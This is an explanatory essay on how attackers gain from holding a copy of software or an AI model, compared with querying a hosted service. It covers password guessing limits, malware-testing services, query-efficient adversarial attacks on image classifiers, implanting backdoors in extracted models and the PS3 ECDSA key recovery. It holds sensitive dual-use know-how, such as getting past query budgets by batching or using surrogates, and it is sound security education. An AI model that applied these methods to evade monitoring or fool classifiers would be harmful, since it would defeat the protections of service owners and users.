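# Attacking a copy you hold versus attacking a service you can only query

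## What changes when the attacker holds a copy

A company can give customers a copy of a program to run on their own equipment, or it can keep the program on its own computers and let customers send requests over a network. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to steal the program, extract a secret key from it, disable its licence check or find inputs that make it fail, though customers may hardly notice it. This distinction has long been familiar in computer security from passwords, encryption, copy protection and online games, and it now matters for AI models too.

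Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who survey the security of AI on phones in *SoK*, describe an app that uses an image classifier to look for signs of melanoma in photographs of skin. The classifier runs on the phone itself. The app turns the user's photograph into an array of numbers, feeds the array to a model file on the device, and displays the prediction with a referral to a dermatologist. A company could instead offer the same classifier as a web service, in which case the app would prepare the photograph, send it to the company's servers, where the model is kept, and display the result. Companies have good reasons to prefer the phone version, because the photographs stay private, the answer arrives sooner and the app works without a connection. But putting the model on users' phones takes it out of the developer's control.

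The *artifact* is the thing being protected. Here it is the model file, but in other cases it is a game, a console's firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the device) or a program with a secret key inside. *Possession* means having a full working copy of the artifact on equipment you control. A *hosted service* is an artifact that stays on its owner's computers and that others can reach only by sending requests.

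### Black box, white box and the grey between

Users of the web version have *black-box access*, meaning they can only choose inputs and see outputs. Someone with the model file on their own machine has *white-box access*, and can read, run, pause and alter the internals. *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (Chow, Eisen and colleagues, 2002) defines the white-box case precisely for encryption software. The attacker runs tools with full privileges on the same computer as the cipher, and can observe the cipher working with the key loaded and see and change every detail of the algorithm. The attacker's goal is to extract the key and use it elsewhere.

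*Grey-box access* lies between black-box and white-box access. The attacker sees inputs and outputs plus some physical leakage. A smart card keeps its key inside a chip, but whoever holds the card can time its responses, measure its power consumption or provoke faults in it. Chow and colleagues point out that even this partial view can greatly weaken security. A white-box attacker doesn't need it because they can read the computation directly.

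AI researchers use the same words a little differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, so a grey-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts by access, and describes how a company can grant one advantage of holding a copy, seeing the internals, without granting the rest. Under what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, an outside auditor can run any procedure on a model indirectly, and can even obtain the *gradient*, the list of how much the model's output changes with each input value or weight. But the auditor cannot copy the parameters, so the company still has the only copy and can log each step or withdraw the access.

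### Five gains and four powers

An attacker who holds the phone model can run as many trials as their computers allow. Each is an *offline trial*, a test on the attacker's own copy that the owner can neither see nor refuse. Unlimited trials and unobserved trials are separate advantages, because the owner of a web service with no cap on requests would still have a record of them.

According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, attackers who rely on queries in mobile settings have to make few of them to avoid detection. One such attack, GenDroid, succeeded 99.12% of the time against Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, with 77 queries on average, where existing methods needed over 1,000. This saving would hardly matter to an attacker with a private copy of the detector, but it could decide whether an attack on a hosted one succeeds. An alarm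 set at several hundred queries would usually miss GenDroid, so counting queries is a weak defence on its own.

Third, the attacker can see the model's internals. An attacker who finds the model file can recover the model's weights and structure and reuse them elsewhere. Huang and colleagues note that recognisable file formats and standard loading code can make this easier. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate gradients exactly instead of estimating them from outputs.

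An attacker who holds a copy also controls how it runs. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) describes attackers who inspect and alter both the stored program and its internal state while it runs. With a debugger or an emulator, they can stop the program, return to an earlier state, change a value and continue. Ordinary requests to a hosted model don't let anyone edit its file, but an attacker with a copy can alter it and use the altered version against other people. Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who extracts a traffic-sign recogniser from an app, implants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern sets off), puts the app back together and places the pattern on real signs.

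Finally, the attacker's copy stays the same even if the company releases a repaired version, so whatever the attacker has learned about that copy remains true.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers has four powers that it largely gives up when it ships copies. It can count requests and impose a *query budget*, a limit on how many inputs an attacker can submit. It can log requests and review the log after an incident. It can block a *flagged query* (a request that its filters mark as suspicious) or close the account. And it can change the model or the filters during an attack, without notice. The service is still open to attack. NIST lists attacks that need only query access, including inputs that evade a classifier, inputs that waste the model's energy and time, and several attacks on the privacy of the training data. But all of these attacks must go through a channel that the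 company controls.

### The argument in four premises

Specialists in software protection call the holder of a copy the "man at the end". Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, contrast this attacker, who has full control of the machines in their own lab, with the remote attacker of ordinary network security, who may start with nothing more than unprivileged access through a web page. The pessimism about protecting shipped software rests on four premises:

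1. Trials on a held copy cost only computing. Long random keys and deliberately slow password checks put pressure on this premise, because they can make computing alone too expensive.
2. Nobody else sees the trials. The hard cases here are programs that need a server in order to keep working, since the server's owner regains some view of what the holder does.
3. Whoever runs code can watch it and alter it. Sealed hardware, which runs code out of reach of the device's own owner, is an attempt to make this false.
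4. No rewriting of the code cancels these advantages while keeping the program useful. Mathematical work on *obfuscation* (rewriting a program so that it works the same but is hard to understand) tests how far this is true.

If all four hold, a protection that consists entirely of code inside the copy lasts only until the attacker has finished studying it.

The last premise needs the qualifier "while keeping the program useful" because perfect hiding is possible in theory. Chow and colleagues consider AES, a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time. For one fixed key, a programmer could in theory replace the whole cipher with a single table that lists the output for every possible input. An attacker could read the entire table and learn nothing beyond inputs and outputs. But the table would take up about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes, and the premise concerns only programs that somebody could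 store and run.

Even in that form, the claim is the least well supported of the four. Chow and colleagues call it "safe to conjecture" that no perfect long-term defence against white-box attacks exists, but they don't prove it. They cite a theorem by Barak and colleagues that no general method can make every program reveal only its input-output behaviour, but note that the theorem leaves open whether particular programs of practical interest, including common ciphers, can be protected this way.

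The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how long the study takes. A motivated attacker with enough time and resources may eventually defeat the protections, according to *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017), and the people who build them mostly accept this. Basile and colleagues describe the aim as delay, with a higher expected cost and a lower expected return for the attacker. On this view, the best result, described in *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019), is an attacker who looks at the protection, decides that the attack would be unprofitable and never starts. If the asset loses most of its value within a few months, a delay of that length may be all its owner needs. Many developers don't add even that much protection. Basile and colleagues cite a study of about 38,000 Android apps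 in which 59% had no protection against either debugging or tampering.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and the key that ships

Cryptographers have planned for captured equipment since the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher, the second of which is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" he meant keeping the code books, tables and machines secret, not the key, because too many people carry them and an army may lose them in any engagement. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the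 enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker has a copy of the system, but it does not help with shipped software because it relies on the key being somewhere else. Kerckhoffs wanted correspondents to remember the key without written notes and to change it whenever they liked. A film player that decrypts protected films offline has to contain the key. Chow and colleagues write that for a conventional cipher program in that position, the usual claims of strength, such as 2^128 operations to break it, "fall essentially to zero", because the attacker can look at the key directly.

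The writer Cory Doctorow made the same point about digital rights management, or DRM, the technical limits that sellers put on what buyers may do with songs, films and books. In the 2004 *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, he said that two people using ordinary encryption share a key and keep it from a third, but in DRM "the attacker is also the recipient". In his follow-up, *drm talk for hp research* (2005), he said that private communication has a sender, a receiver and an attacker, while DRM has only a sender and an attacker. Kerckhoffs advised putting all the secrecy into the key and keeping the key from the enemy. A DRM seller can't follow that advice, because the product works only if the seller delivers the key to the attacker.

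Kerckhoffs also rejected the argument, made by some authorities of his day, that a cipher need only resist attack for three or four hours because wartime orders matter no longer than that. A besieged commander's report to the relieving army stays sensitive for more than a day, and once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every other message under the same key. Chow and colleagues accept temporary protection, and suggest regular software updates so that each version need only hold out for a limited period. They differ from Kerckhoffs partly because of circumstances, since he did not trust an army to change its keys reliably during a long campaign, whereas a software company can send out an update overnight. But his objection about shared keys still applies, because an update cannot protect anything that the old key has already unlocked.

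### Open source code, and breaks that spread

Possessing a copy of a program is different from the program being open source, which means that its human-readable code is published. Casper and colleagues class source code, along with documentation and training data, as "outside-the-box" information, separate from white-box access to the system itself. A bank may run open-source server software that anyone can read and still count, log and refuse requests to its own installation. Conversely, everyone who installs a phone app has a copy of it, even if nobody has published its source code. Kerckhoffs's principle does not require publication either. Petitcolas notes that designers need only treat the method as public while they create it. Similarly, Basile and colleagues want software protection vendors to be open about their tools, but see no conflict in customers keeping the unprotected code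 and the tool settings secret.

The other confusion is with a break that spreads to every copy. Schneier (2017), in *Class Breaks*, contrasts this with picking mechanical locks, where each lock is a new job. In software, one skilled person can work out an attack and write a program that lets people with no skill carry it out. In *Separating Data Ownership and Device Ownership*, Schneier argues that a DRM system has to withstand the smartest and best-funded attacker, because everyone else can use that attacker's tool.

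Holding a copy makes an attacker more likely to find a break that also works on other copies, since identical copies share the same flaws, but it does not guarantee one. Chow and colleagues designed their system to tolerate an attacker who kept using one compromised machine, provided that the attacker could not extract a key that worked on others. They also proposed generating different versions of the code for different sites, so that a ready-made attack on one might fail on the next. A break can also reach machines that the attacker has never held. Schneier gives the example of a flaw in internet-connected video recorders and webcams that let attackers recruit other people's devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one attacker controls.

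## Unlimited and unobserved trials

Password guessing is a good test of the first two premises, that trials on a held copy require only computation and that nobody else sees them. Each trial is one guess, so we can count how many guesses an attacker gets with a copy and without one.

A website can check passwords without storing them. When a user chooses a password, the site runs it through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length string and that nobody has a practical way to reverse. The site keeps only this string, the hash. At each login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A careful site also hashes each password with a *salt*, a random value that differs between accounts. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, so an attacker can't test one guess against every account at once.

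A thief who copies the file of hashes can't read the passwords from it. But the hash function is public and the salts are stored beside the hashes, so the thief can run the site's password check on their own computer. Testing guesses this way is called *offline guessing*, and typing them into the site's login page is called *online guessing*.

### A million guesses or a hundred trillion

*An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, by Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, suggests that a password is probably safe from online guessing if it can survive roughly 10^6 (a million) guesses, and from offline guessing if it can survive roughly 10^14 (a hundred trillion). A million online guesses at one account in a year is about one every half minute, which only a very poorly monitored site would miss. A hundred trillion offline guesses take about 28 hours at a billion a second.

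A password that can survive a billion guesses falls between the two figures. It is a thousand times stronger than the online threshold requires, but a determined offline attacker will still crack it. The paper therefore regards strengthening a password beyond the lower threshold as wasted effort if it still falls short of the upper one.

They also think that people worry too much about offline guessing, which was relevant in only a minority of the breaches reported around the time they wrote. If the site stored its passwords as plain text, the thief can read them without guessing. If the site hashed them properly but notices the theft, it can make everyone choose a new password. The stolen passwords then no longer work on that site, though they may work elsewhere because people reuse passwords. Noticing the theft therefore matters a great deal, even though nobody can watch the guesses.

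### What an attempt limit buys

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, 2025) sets the US government's current rules on passwords. Under its section *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a site must disable a password or other login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a lucky guess and the trouble of restoring locked accounts, and uses a six-digit code as an example.

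Suppose a randomly chosen six-digit PIN protects an account. There are a million possible PINs, so an attacker with 100 tries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Now suppose the attacker has stolen the hash of the PIN and can test ten guesses a second. They can try all million PINs in about 28 hours, so they are certain to find the right one.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies only to consecutive failed guesses. NIST recommends that a site disregard earlier failures once the real user logs in, because otherwise ordinary typing mistakes would eventually lock everyone out. But if the owner logs in every day, a patient attacker can make 99 guesses, wait for the counter to reset, and make 99 more, for a total of about 36,000 guesses a year. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, a rule in version 4 of that software security group's standard for web applications,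 permits 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. That is 876,000 a year, close to the million that Florêncio and colleagues use as their online threshold.

| Attacker's position | Guesses | Chance of finding a random six-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 consecutive failures allowed, owner never logs in | 100 in total | 0.01% |
| 100 consecutive failures allowed, owner logs in daily | about 36,000 a year | 3.6% in a year |
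| 100 failures allowed each hour | 876,000 a year | 87.6% in a year |
| Stolen hash, ten guesses a second | 1,000,000 in 28 hours | 100% |

The table's figures are for an attacker who never repeats a guess and a site that takes no other measures. In practice, the site would probably take some. OWASP's rule is one of several measures, including growing delays between attempts and extra checks when someone logs in from a new device. Still, two limits that both use the number 100 can differ by a factor of more than 8,000 in how many guesses they allow over a year, so we can't judge a query budget without knowing what resets it.

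A limit on guesses per account also doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't care which account they open. Someone who makes 100 guesses at each of 10,000 accounts with random six-digit PINs can expect to get into one of them.

Most people don't choose passwords at random, which makes them easier to guess. NIST therefore requires sites to refuse any password on a list of common or compromised ones. The list only needs to cover passwords an attacker would likely try before reaching the limit on guesses, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer. NIST still requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection, which is hard to explain by online guessing alone.

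A strict limit on login attempts lets anyone who knows a username lock out the account's owner by failing on purpose, so sites can't make the query budget as small as they might like. In ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user cited this problem and asked the North American registry of internet addresses to raise its limit from five attempts to something closer to 100.

### A price on each guess

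A site can't limit the number of guesses against a stolen hash file, but it can decide in advance how much computing each guess takes. A password hashing scheme takes a *cost factor*, a setting that determines how much computing goes into one hash. The site does this computing once per login, while the attacker has to do it for every guess. NIST recommends setting the cost factor as high as possible without slowing logins too much, and raising it as computers get faster.

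Suppose an attacker rents a machine for 10 cents an hour. This price is invented, but the ratios between the costs don't depend on it. If the hash is slow enough to limit the machine to ten guesses a second, trying all million PINs costs $2.78, and trying a hundred trillion passwords costs $278 million. If the hash is fast enough for the same machine to make a billion guesses a second, trying the hundred trillion passwords also costs only $2.78.

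Slow hashing makes each guess more expensive for the attacker but doesn't limit the number of guesses. It can protect a fairly good password, because hardly anyone will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to break into an email account. It can't do much for a six-digit PIN, because making a million guesses cost $278 million would require the site to spend $278 on computing for every login.

NIST also recommends an additional calculation after the ordinary hash, using a secret key that the site keeps apart from the password file, preferably inside protected hardware. Someone who steals only the file can't test any guesses, because they lack the key needed to complete the password check. They must either steal the key too or guess through the login page. Phones protect even short PINs in a similar way, with an attempt counter inside a chip.

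### Large searches, and searches that only look large

The main objection to worrying about unlimited trials is that they are useless against many secrets. A 128-bit key chosen truly at random is one of 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would need nearly 11 trillion years to try them all. Encryption in general relies on having too many keys to search, since anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can test keys against it offline for as long as they like.

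The objection is correct, but it applies only when the attacker can do no better than try every string of the right length. The difficulty of guessing a secret depends on how many candidates it could really have come from. This is convenient to measure in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely candidates, so 20 bits means about a million candidates and 30 bits about a billion. A string that is 160 bits long can have far fewer than 160 bits of uncertainty.

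An old puzzle in cryptography turned out to be a case of this. In 2000 a US government standard for digital signatures adopted a set of *elliptic curves*, equations on which the signatures' security depends. Most of the possible equations are safe as far as anyone knows, but somebody might be able to engineer a weak one. To show that nobody had, the standard published a "seed" for each curve, a 160-bit string whose hash fixes one of the numbers in the equation. But the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), never explained where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seeds until it got a curve it could break. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the suspicion was not absurd, because the agency did put a backdoor into another standard, the random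 number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

The best clue came from Jerry Solinas, who worked at the agency. He thought the seeds were hashes of a joke sentence, something like a request that he and a colleague get a raise, but he couldn't remember the wording. Anyone could test a candidate sentence by hashing it and comparing the result with the published seeds. These offline trials were free, private and unlimited, but for years none produced a match.

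In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, not from a sentence. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, and here that number was the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) programmed the procedure himself to check the claim, and describes it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The program took the generator's output 20 bytes at a time, tried each piece as a seed, and discarded it if the resulting curve was unsuitable. The seed for P-256, one of the standard curves, came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. It was the 1,842nd string the run produced, counting the unsuitable ones.

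The search was small. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. The latest of the main seeds, for a curve called P-224, was the 7,026th string in its run, so checking that many strings for every possible second means about 440 billion comparisons, which takes around 12 hours at ten million comparisons a second. There are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible 160-bit strings, too many to search with any amount of computing.

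For 26 years, anybody could have found the answer with modest computing if they had guessed what kind of answer to look for. Cook similarly says that the work took a lot of brute force, plus some cleverness in coming up with possibilities to check. Unlimited trials did not help the people who were hashing sentences, because the right answer was not among their candidates.

The discovery makes the curves look safer, and it doesn't help anyone break them, because the seeds were never secret. People feared that the agency had enough freedom in choosing the seeds to land on a weak curve. Valsorda calculates that, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had "barely 30 bits of freedom". A hypothetical attack described by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange would have used 70. The procedure yields about twice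 as many valid seeds as the standard includes, and nobody knows why the others were left out, but Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this generously. If someone had used the same generator to make a *secret* key, though, an attacker with a way to test guesses could have recovered it by trying every starting time.

People are now making passwords with a similar weakness by asking AI models for them. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked several models from early 2026 to generate a password, starting a new conversation each time. In 50 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character string came up 18 times. A popular strength meter rated one of the models' passwords at about 100 bits. From the frequency of each character at each position, Irregular estimated the real uncertainty of Claude's 16-character passwords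 at about 27 bits, compared with 98 for random passwords of that length. For a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, it used the probabilities the model assigned to each character and got about 20 bits, compared with an expected figure of over 120.

Irregular says that a standard computer could guess such passwords within seconds, but this assumes a fast hash and no limit on attempts. At ten guesses a second, 27 bits would take one machine about five months. But an average like 27 bits understates the danger when one password is so common. An attacker who knew that a password came from this model and this prompt would have a 36% chance of getting it on the first guess. They wouldn't need the hash file, and a limit of 100 attempts would do little to stop them.

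Real attackers will rarely know the prompt, and the passwords vary with its wording. AI coding agents, which can run programs, often call a proper random number generator instead. But they don't always, and a developer may never notice which method the agent used. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for typical fragments of these passwords and found dozens of results.

### Testing malware where the vendors can't see

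For someone guessing a password, the number of trials matters most. If the site records a wrong guess but doesn't act on it, that usually makes no difference, because the password stays the same. A malware author cares much more about being unobserved than about having unlimited trials. A handful of tests may be enough to show whether antivirus programs will detect a new piece of malware, but if an antivirus company sees even one of those tests, it can examine the file and add it to its blocklist.

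Antivirus companies ship their products to customers, so a malware author can buy one, install it on a computer with no network connection and test files against it in private. If the product flags a file, the author disguises the file and tries again. Criminals call this disguising "crypting", which the US Justice Department, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), defines as using software "to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect". But victims use many different antivirus products, and keeping up-to-date copies of them all is tedious.

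Public scanning sites such as VirusTotal run an uploaded file through dozens of antivirus engines and report what each one found. VirusTotal also shares files with the antivirus companies, which helps defenders and makes it a poor place to test malware in secret. Criminals have therefore paid for *counter-antivirus services*, which do the same scanning but promise to share nothing with the antivirus companies. Scan4You, which two men ran from Latvia, was among the largest. According to the US Justice Department, one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops.

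A more recent example was AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) describes as a large-scale service for checking whether various antivirus tools could detect a piece of malware. On 27 May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized its website, three related crypting domains and a server. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, which The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* describes as a campaign against cybercriminal organisations over the previous two years.

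Customers of such a service give up some of the privacy they would have with their own copies. The antivirus companies don't see the customers' files, but the operator does, and customers have only the operator's word about what it keeps. If the police obtain the server, they may be able to read any records on it. An author who tests at home on a computer disconnected from the internet doesn't run these risks.

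Antivirus companies have also made private testing less informative by moving part of the detection onto their own servers. In *cloud-based detection*, the program on the customer's computer sends the company a description of an unfamiliar file, or sometimes the file itself, and waits for a verdict. A malware author who disconnects the computer learns only whether the local part of the product detects the file. The file may pass that test and still be caught on a victim's computer, where the cloud check is working. Leaving the connection on makes the test more accurate, but it also sends the company the file or a description of it.

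Private testing is still useful to the malware author. Some victims' computers are offline or have cloud checks switched off. A file that fails the local check will also probably fail everywhere, so the author can at least discard the worst attempts in private. The antivirus company, meanwhile, has to find the reports that matter among an enormous number about harmless unfamiliar files.

### What a log is worth if nobody reads it

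If a site logs every failed login but no person or program reads the log, the log does little to hinder an online attacker, at least while the attack is under way. The attacker is still slower than an offline one, because each guess has to go through the site, but in practice their guesses are also unobserved.

An attempt limit is useful because a program checks the count at every login, but that count covers only one account. Someone who tries the same 50 common passwords on a million accounts makes 50 million guesses without reaching 100 failures on any of them. To detect this, the site has to compare accounts with each other or look for unusual logins. Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2015) write that large providers use such "back-end smarts" to cope with the faults of passwords. A small site with the same records but nobody to analyse them benefits much less, and an AI company's power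 to ban accounts likewise depends on recognising which accounts to ban.

An unread log is still better than no log, because somebody may read it later. After a break-in, the owner can use it to find out which accounts the attacker got into, close them and perhaps give the police some evidence. When an attacker tests guesses against a stolen hash file, the owner can never review those guesses, because no computer the owner can reach has a record of them.

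Scan4You shows that there can be long gaps between recording suspicious queries, noticing them and stopping the people behind them. The service kept its customers' files away from antivirus companies, but it also let customers check whether security products were blocking a web address, which required querying the companies' own servers. In 2012, researchers at Trend Micro, one of those companies, noticed that computers in Latvia were sending queries about certain addresses minutes before criminals used them in attacks. The researchers traced the queries to Scan4You. Police arrested the two men behind the service in 2017, and it kept testing malware for paying customers for most of the five years in between.

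## Reading the internals: gradients, firmware dumps and controlled execution

A thief with a stolen password file learns little from reading it and can only use it to test guesses. Other artifacts reveal much more, so the third premise, that whoever runs code can watch and alter it, matters more for them. An attacker can use an image classifier's weights to work out which changes to a picture will mislead it, and can read a console's firmware to learn exactly what the console checks before it starts a game.

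### Which way to push each pixel

An image classifier calculates a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. To the classifier, a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high is 150,528 numbers, a red, green and blue value for each pixel. Suppose an attacker wants the melanoma classifier to label a malignant mole harmless after changing the photograph so slightly that nobody notices. The attacker can use the gradient to work out whether to raise or lower each number, and how much doing so affects the scores.

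Tiny changes add up across 150,528 numbers. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each number by at most 0.05. If the score changes at a rate of 0.001 per unit for a typical number, moving every number in its best direction shifts the score by roughly 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about 7.5, which could easily change the label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves all the numbers in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, because the gradient changes as the picture does.

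Someone with the weights can get the gradient by running the model forwards on the picture and then working backwards from the score to the input. One backward pass gives all 150,528 entries and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions. The standard toolkits include this kind of calculation because developers also use it to train models.

Someone who sees only the scores has to estimate the gradient. The obvious way is a two-sided finite difference. The attacker gets the score with one number raised by a small amount h, gets it again with that number lowered by h, and divides the difference between the scores by 2h. That takes two queries per number, or 301,056 queries for one gradient, which would take three and a half days at one query a second. Ten steps of PGD would need more than three million queries.

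### How few queries are enough

Practical attacks need far fewer queries, because the attacker only needs a change that works, not the whole gradient. Some attacks nudge all the numbers at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the scores. Averaging a batch of these measurements gives a rough gradient. Others skip the gradient and keep random changes that help. Square Attack, for example, adds coloured squares of different sizes until the classifier gets the picture wrong.

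In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) compared their method, RIBA, with two random-search attacks. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and allowed up to 10,000 queries for each.

| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Median queries | Success on ViT-B/16 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
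| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,021 | 80.4% | 690 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 31 | 99.9% | 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 66 | 100% | 79 |

ViT-B/16 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so estimating one gradient by finite differences would take about 3,000 times as many queries as Square Attack's median of 102. RIBA saves queries partly by searching for a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 numbers, and enlarging it to fit the photograph. The medians leave out failed attacks, and some pictures need many more queries than the median. On the 5% of Inception-v3 pictures that were hardest for each attack, Square Attack needed 2,779 queries on average and RIBA 2,069.

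All three attacks rely on seeing the scores. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can't tell when a change has helped a little. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that attacks take dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that attacks aiming for one particular wrong label usually take 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the service returns only labels. The owner of a hosted classifier can therefore make attacks take many more queries by withholding the scores, but a company that ships the weights can't withhold them.

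Attackers can recover much of this loss by using the gradient of a *surrogate model*, a model they hold that behaves enough like the target to be studied in its place. A picture altered to fool one classifier sometimes fools another, which researchers call transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which the attacker prepares the picture entirely on surrogates, without querying the target. Transfer is unreliable, but it can also reduce the number of queries that a query-based attack needs. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, a label-only attack on the ResNet-50 classifier needed 10,522 queries on average. Starting from a pattern made on a surrogate cut the average to 2,350, and the attack succeeded on half the pictures within 12 queries, too few for any sensible query budget to prevent.

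White-box access to a classifier therefore gives less of an advantage than the figure of 301,056 suggests. Krone and colleagues also attacked a model trained specifically to resist altered pictures. PGD, using the weights and up to 10,000 steps, fooled it on 18% of pictures, and RIBA, using only the scores, also fooled it on 18%, with a median of 414 queries. The test used just 100 pictures, and stronger white-box attacks than PGD exist, so the tie may not hold in general. Even where it does, an attacker with the weights still has the advantage of working in private.

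The owner of a hosted classifier also has to count pictures, not just requests, because an attack can send many pictures in one request. On small pictures, RIBA needed 107 queries on average when it sent them one at a time. When Krone and colleagues let it send 64 pictures together, it sent more pictures in total but called the model only 13 times, which a limit on requests alone would hardly catch.

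### What a firmware dump gives

Query attacks on classifiers work because the score shows whether the attacker is getting closer. A console that checks a digital signature gives no such feedback. A file with one wrong bit fails in the same way as a file of random noise, so an outsider learns almost nothing from each failure, which makes reading the internals far more useful here.

A *firmware dump* is a copy of the software in a device's memory, saved as a file that an attacker can study on an ordinary computer. The most interesting part is usually the loader, a small program that checks the next piece of software and starts it. The attacker can see which checks the loader makes, in what order, and which ones its programmers forgot, and can look for faults for months without switching the device on.

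They may also be able to run, pause and rewind the dump in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware. This is safer than experimenting on the real device. People who had broken into Nintendo's Wii said its software was so fragile that one of their biggest problems was damaging consoles with no way to repair them.

Console manufacturers encrypt their firmware, so a raw dump may be unreadable. But the console has to decrypt the software to run it.

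### How Sony lost its signing keys

In December 2010 the group fail0verflow explained at a hacker conference in Germany how it had broken the security of Sony's PlayStation 3 (slides by bushing, marcan and colleagues, *Console Hacking 2010*, 2010). The console started up through a chain of loaders, each of which decrypted the next piece of software and checked Sony's signature on it. The loaders ran on an isolated processor core, whose memory the rest of the console couldn't read.

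The group built on an earlier break, a USB device called PSJailbreak. The device reported one length for a block of data when the console first requested it and a different length on the next request. The mismatch caused the console to run the attacker's code with the operating system's privileges. The isolated core remained intact, but it decrypted whatever the main processor sent it, with no check on the purpose of the request. The group sent it Sony's encrypted programs and collected the readable versions. They could now use their own console as a black box and send it unlimited queries that Sony couldn't see.

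The console's hard drive had a similar weakness, because it encrypted every sector the same way. A user could copy a film onto the drive, find the sectors it occupied, overwrite them with encrypted data from elsewhere on the drive, and play the film back. The console would then decrypt that data as though it were part of the film.

The next step was to get inside the isolated core. One loader copied a revocation list, Sony's list of software that the console should refuse, into its protected memory. It read the list's length from the list itself. The group supplied a list with an enormous stated length, so the copy overwrote the loader's code with theirs. That code then sent out the loader's decryption keys.

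With these keys they could read Sony's software, but they couldn't sign their own. A console needs only a public key to check signatures, and Sony kept the private key that makes them. The group got the private key from a mistake in the signatures.

Sony used a signature method called ECDSA. The signer turns the file into a number *z* with a hash function, picks a random number *k*, and calculates a number *r* from *k*. With the private key *d*, the signer then works out

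s = (z + r d) / k mod n

and publishes *r* and *s* as the signature. Here *n* is a fixed public number, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Each signature gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*. Working backwards from *r* to *k* is a problem that nobody has a practical way to solve.

This works only if the signer picks a new *k* each time, and Sony used the same one repeatedly. Signatures that share *k* also share *r*, so anyone who compares them can see the repetition. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *d*:

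k = (z1 − z2) / (s1 − s2) mod n

The attacker then puts *k* back into the first equation to get the private key:

d = (s1 k − z1) / r mod n

For example, suppose n = 23 and r = 3, and the two files have z1 = 4 and z2 = 10, with s1 = 5 and s2 = 20. Then z1 − z2 is −6, which equals 17 mod 23, and s1 − s2 is −15, which equals 8. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24, which equals 1 mod 23. So k is 17 × 3 = 51, which equals 5 mod 23. The private key is (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 21 / 3 = 7. Sony's numbers were dozens of digits long, but a computer does the same arithmetic almost instantly.

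The group could now produce signatures that a console could not distinguish from Sony's. The transcript of their talk, *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), lists keys for the operating system, installable packages and revocation lists, among others. They did not yet have the keys for games or for the layer beneath the operating system, because they had not obtained readable copies of the loaders for those. But one speaker said, "Everything that you need to get these keys is inside the PS3".

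The group never had to send Sony a query. The final calculation doesn't require a console, since a remote attacker who obtained two such signatures from a server could do it too. But Sony's signatures were inside encrypted files and the constants needed to use them were in the loaders, so the group was able to discover Sony's mistake because they had a console.

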